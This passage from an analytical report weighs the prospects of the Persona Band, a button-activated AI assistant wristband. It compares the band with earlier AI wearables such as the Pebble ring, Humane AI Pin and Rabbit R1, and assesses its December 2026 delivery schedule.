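The best evidence that people can like a press-to-talk device comes from the Pebble Index 01, a ring. Journalists first tried it in January at CES, a large electronics show, where Android Authority's *The best thing I found at CES 2026 isn't a phone* (2026) singled it out. Once the ring was on sale, Cooper's *Pebble Index 01 AI ring review* (2026) called it cheap, low-tech and very useful. Jimenez's *Pebble Index 01 Review* (2026) recommended it to habitual note-takers and busy people on the move. LordOfTheSmartRings,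 whose reviewer has tested more than a dozen smart rings, judged it perhaps the most interesting wearable of the year.

These reviews praise a device that does much less than Persona promises. The ring's recordings go to the owner's phone, where software turns them into notes or reminders without the internet. If the software mishears a word, the owner can play the recording back, but an assistant that mishears an order may already have acted on it. The reviews support Persona's choice of a button, but they don't show that people will want to run errands this way.

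Devices with broader aims have had a worse reception. Button, designed by two former Apple employees, was due in December at almost the same price as the Persona Band, and it also lets its owner press it and speak to a chatbot. Gizmodo's *Button, an AI Gadget From Former Apple Staff* dismissed it as offering "a whole lot of nothing". The article judged the announcement, before anyone could buy the device, and a critic could say much the same about Persona.

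According to Sacra's *Why Meta bought Limitless*, Friend had sold only $348,000 worth of pendants by September 2025, less than it spent on the subway campaign, and shifted its focus to a web chatbot the next month. It has since introduced a new pendant that adds a speaker and newer AI models. Campbell (2026), in *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse*, found Friend's ideas about how people should use AI as off-putting as before.

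Amazon and Meta have both launched new AI devices since December 2025, when Meta bought the pendant maker Limitless and stopped selling its device. Sacra was therefore premature in taking the purchase and the end of sales as a sign that the whole category was dying. The launches show that large companies want to be in this market, but they don't yet show that many customers want the devices.

### The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

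Much of the skepticism comes from two devices from 2024. The Humane AI Pin, a badge worn on the shirt, cost $699 plus $24 a month. Humane intended it as a full alternative to a smartphone, according to Domus' *Humane reveals the AI Pin, its first post-smartphone device* (2023). The owner pressed a touchpad to ask a question, and a small laser could project text onto their palm.

Humane's pin was slow, often wrong and prone to overheating. The reviewer Marques Brownlee called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed", according to Scientific American. Humane closed in early 2025 and sold most of the company to HP for $116 million. It also switched off the servers, so the pins lost almost all their functions.

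The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld device with a small screen, came closer to Persona's idea because Rabbit promised that it would operate other services for its owner. At launch it connected only to Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney, and reviewers found it unreliable even with those. Journalists also ran its software as an app on an ordinary Android phone, which made it hard to see why anyone needed the device.

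Persona avoids several of these faults. The band is much cheaper than the AI Pin, has no subscription, has no projector to heat up and doesn't try to replace the phone. Persona also lists more integrations than the R1 had at launch, and AI models are far more capable than they were in 2024.

The band also depends on the company's servers as completely as the AI Pin did, so it could become useless if Persona closed. The Pebble ring is safer in this respect because its main functions run on the phone. Persona also has to complete errands reliably, which the R1 failed to do, and even the best current agents fail many of the harder ones. Its assistant already works in iMessage, so people can use it on a phone without the band.

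### Phones, watches and earbuds

Many people already own something that could do the band's job. *Pebble Proves the Ring Might Just be the Ideal Form Factor* (Ortolani, 2026) lists the Siri app on the Apple Watch, Meta AI on Ray-Ban glasses and Gemini Live on Google's Pixel Buds. A Persona user may not need to switch assistants, because Persona takes requests by text and someone with an Apple Watch or AirPods can ask Siri to send a text. If that works with Persona's account in iMessage, the user would get much of what the band offers at no extra cost.

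Supporters of separate devices reply that phones and watches take too many steps. Semafor's *A new $75 AI ring finally gets hardware right* accepts that a phone could do what the Pebble ring does, but argues that a passing thought can be lost while unlocking the phone and opening an app. Tsai (2025), in *Pebble Index*, did not want another device, but counted four taps to add a spoken reminder on an Apple Watch. Siri needed no taps but often misread the request, for instance by treating a place mentioned in a note as the location for the reminder. Outside apps also can't take over the watch's hardware buttons, so Persona couldn't simply reproduce its band in software.

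The reply is more convincing for notes than for errands, because people can lose a thought while unlocking a phone but rarely forget that they need a ride to the airport. If the band saved ten seconds on each of five requests a day, it would save about five hours over a year. Having to take out the phone to approve purchases would reduce that saving. The band makes most sense for people who send many small requests while their hands are busy and who don't already wear a watch.

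The band would also make Persona less dependent on Apple, which decides what happens in Messages and on the Apple Watch. A button on Persona's own device would always open its assistant. But if the band reaches the internet through an iPhone, the company will still depend on Apple's rules for accessories and apps.

### Release status on December 6, 2026

Antipov reported in October that Persona planned its first deliveries for December 2026. As of December 6, the company still had 25 days to meet that date. The lack of reviews is weak evidence of a delay, since companies often hold back reviews until a product ships and a startup may have few units to lend.

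The schedule is ambitious. Yadegari left MyFitnessPal in June, so a December delivery would give his new company about six months to produce a finished device. Meta, which has far more engineers and money, took a little under a year to bring the Muse Charm from concept to customers, and 财联社 reports that the company is proud of that pace.

Pebble's ring shows how such a plan can slip. Pebble announced it in December 2025 and planned to begin shipping in March 2026. Wareable expected little trouble because the company had just released two watches (*The Pebble Index 01 is a $75 smart ring without a battery*). By July 24, mass production had started, but the first orders were not due to leave until the following week, according to Pebble's *Index 01 Is In Mass Production!* (2026). More than 200 people had tested the ring by then, and some found that it felt slightly smaller than the sizing kit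 had suggested, so Pebble asked buyers to check their size again. The company has since shipped more than 15,000 rings, GeekRadar reports.

A similar four-month delay would move the Persona Band to April 2027. Persona has some advantages, because it has far fewer preorders to fill than the 13,000 Pebble had in July, and a wristband needs fewer sizes than a ring. But a small order also gives a company less influence over a busy factory, and four colors in three materials could mean up to 12 versions.

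The band's release may also depend on Persona's separate app, which is still in preparation and has no reported release date. If the band connects by Bluetooth, it will probably need the app, because iMessage cannot pair with a wristband or receive audio directly from one. Apple would have to approve the app before iPhone owners could install it from the App Store.
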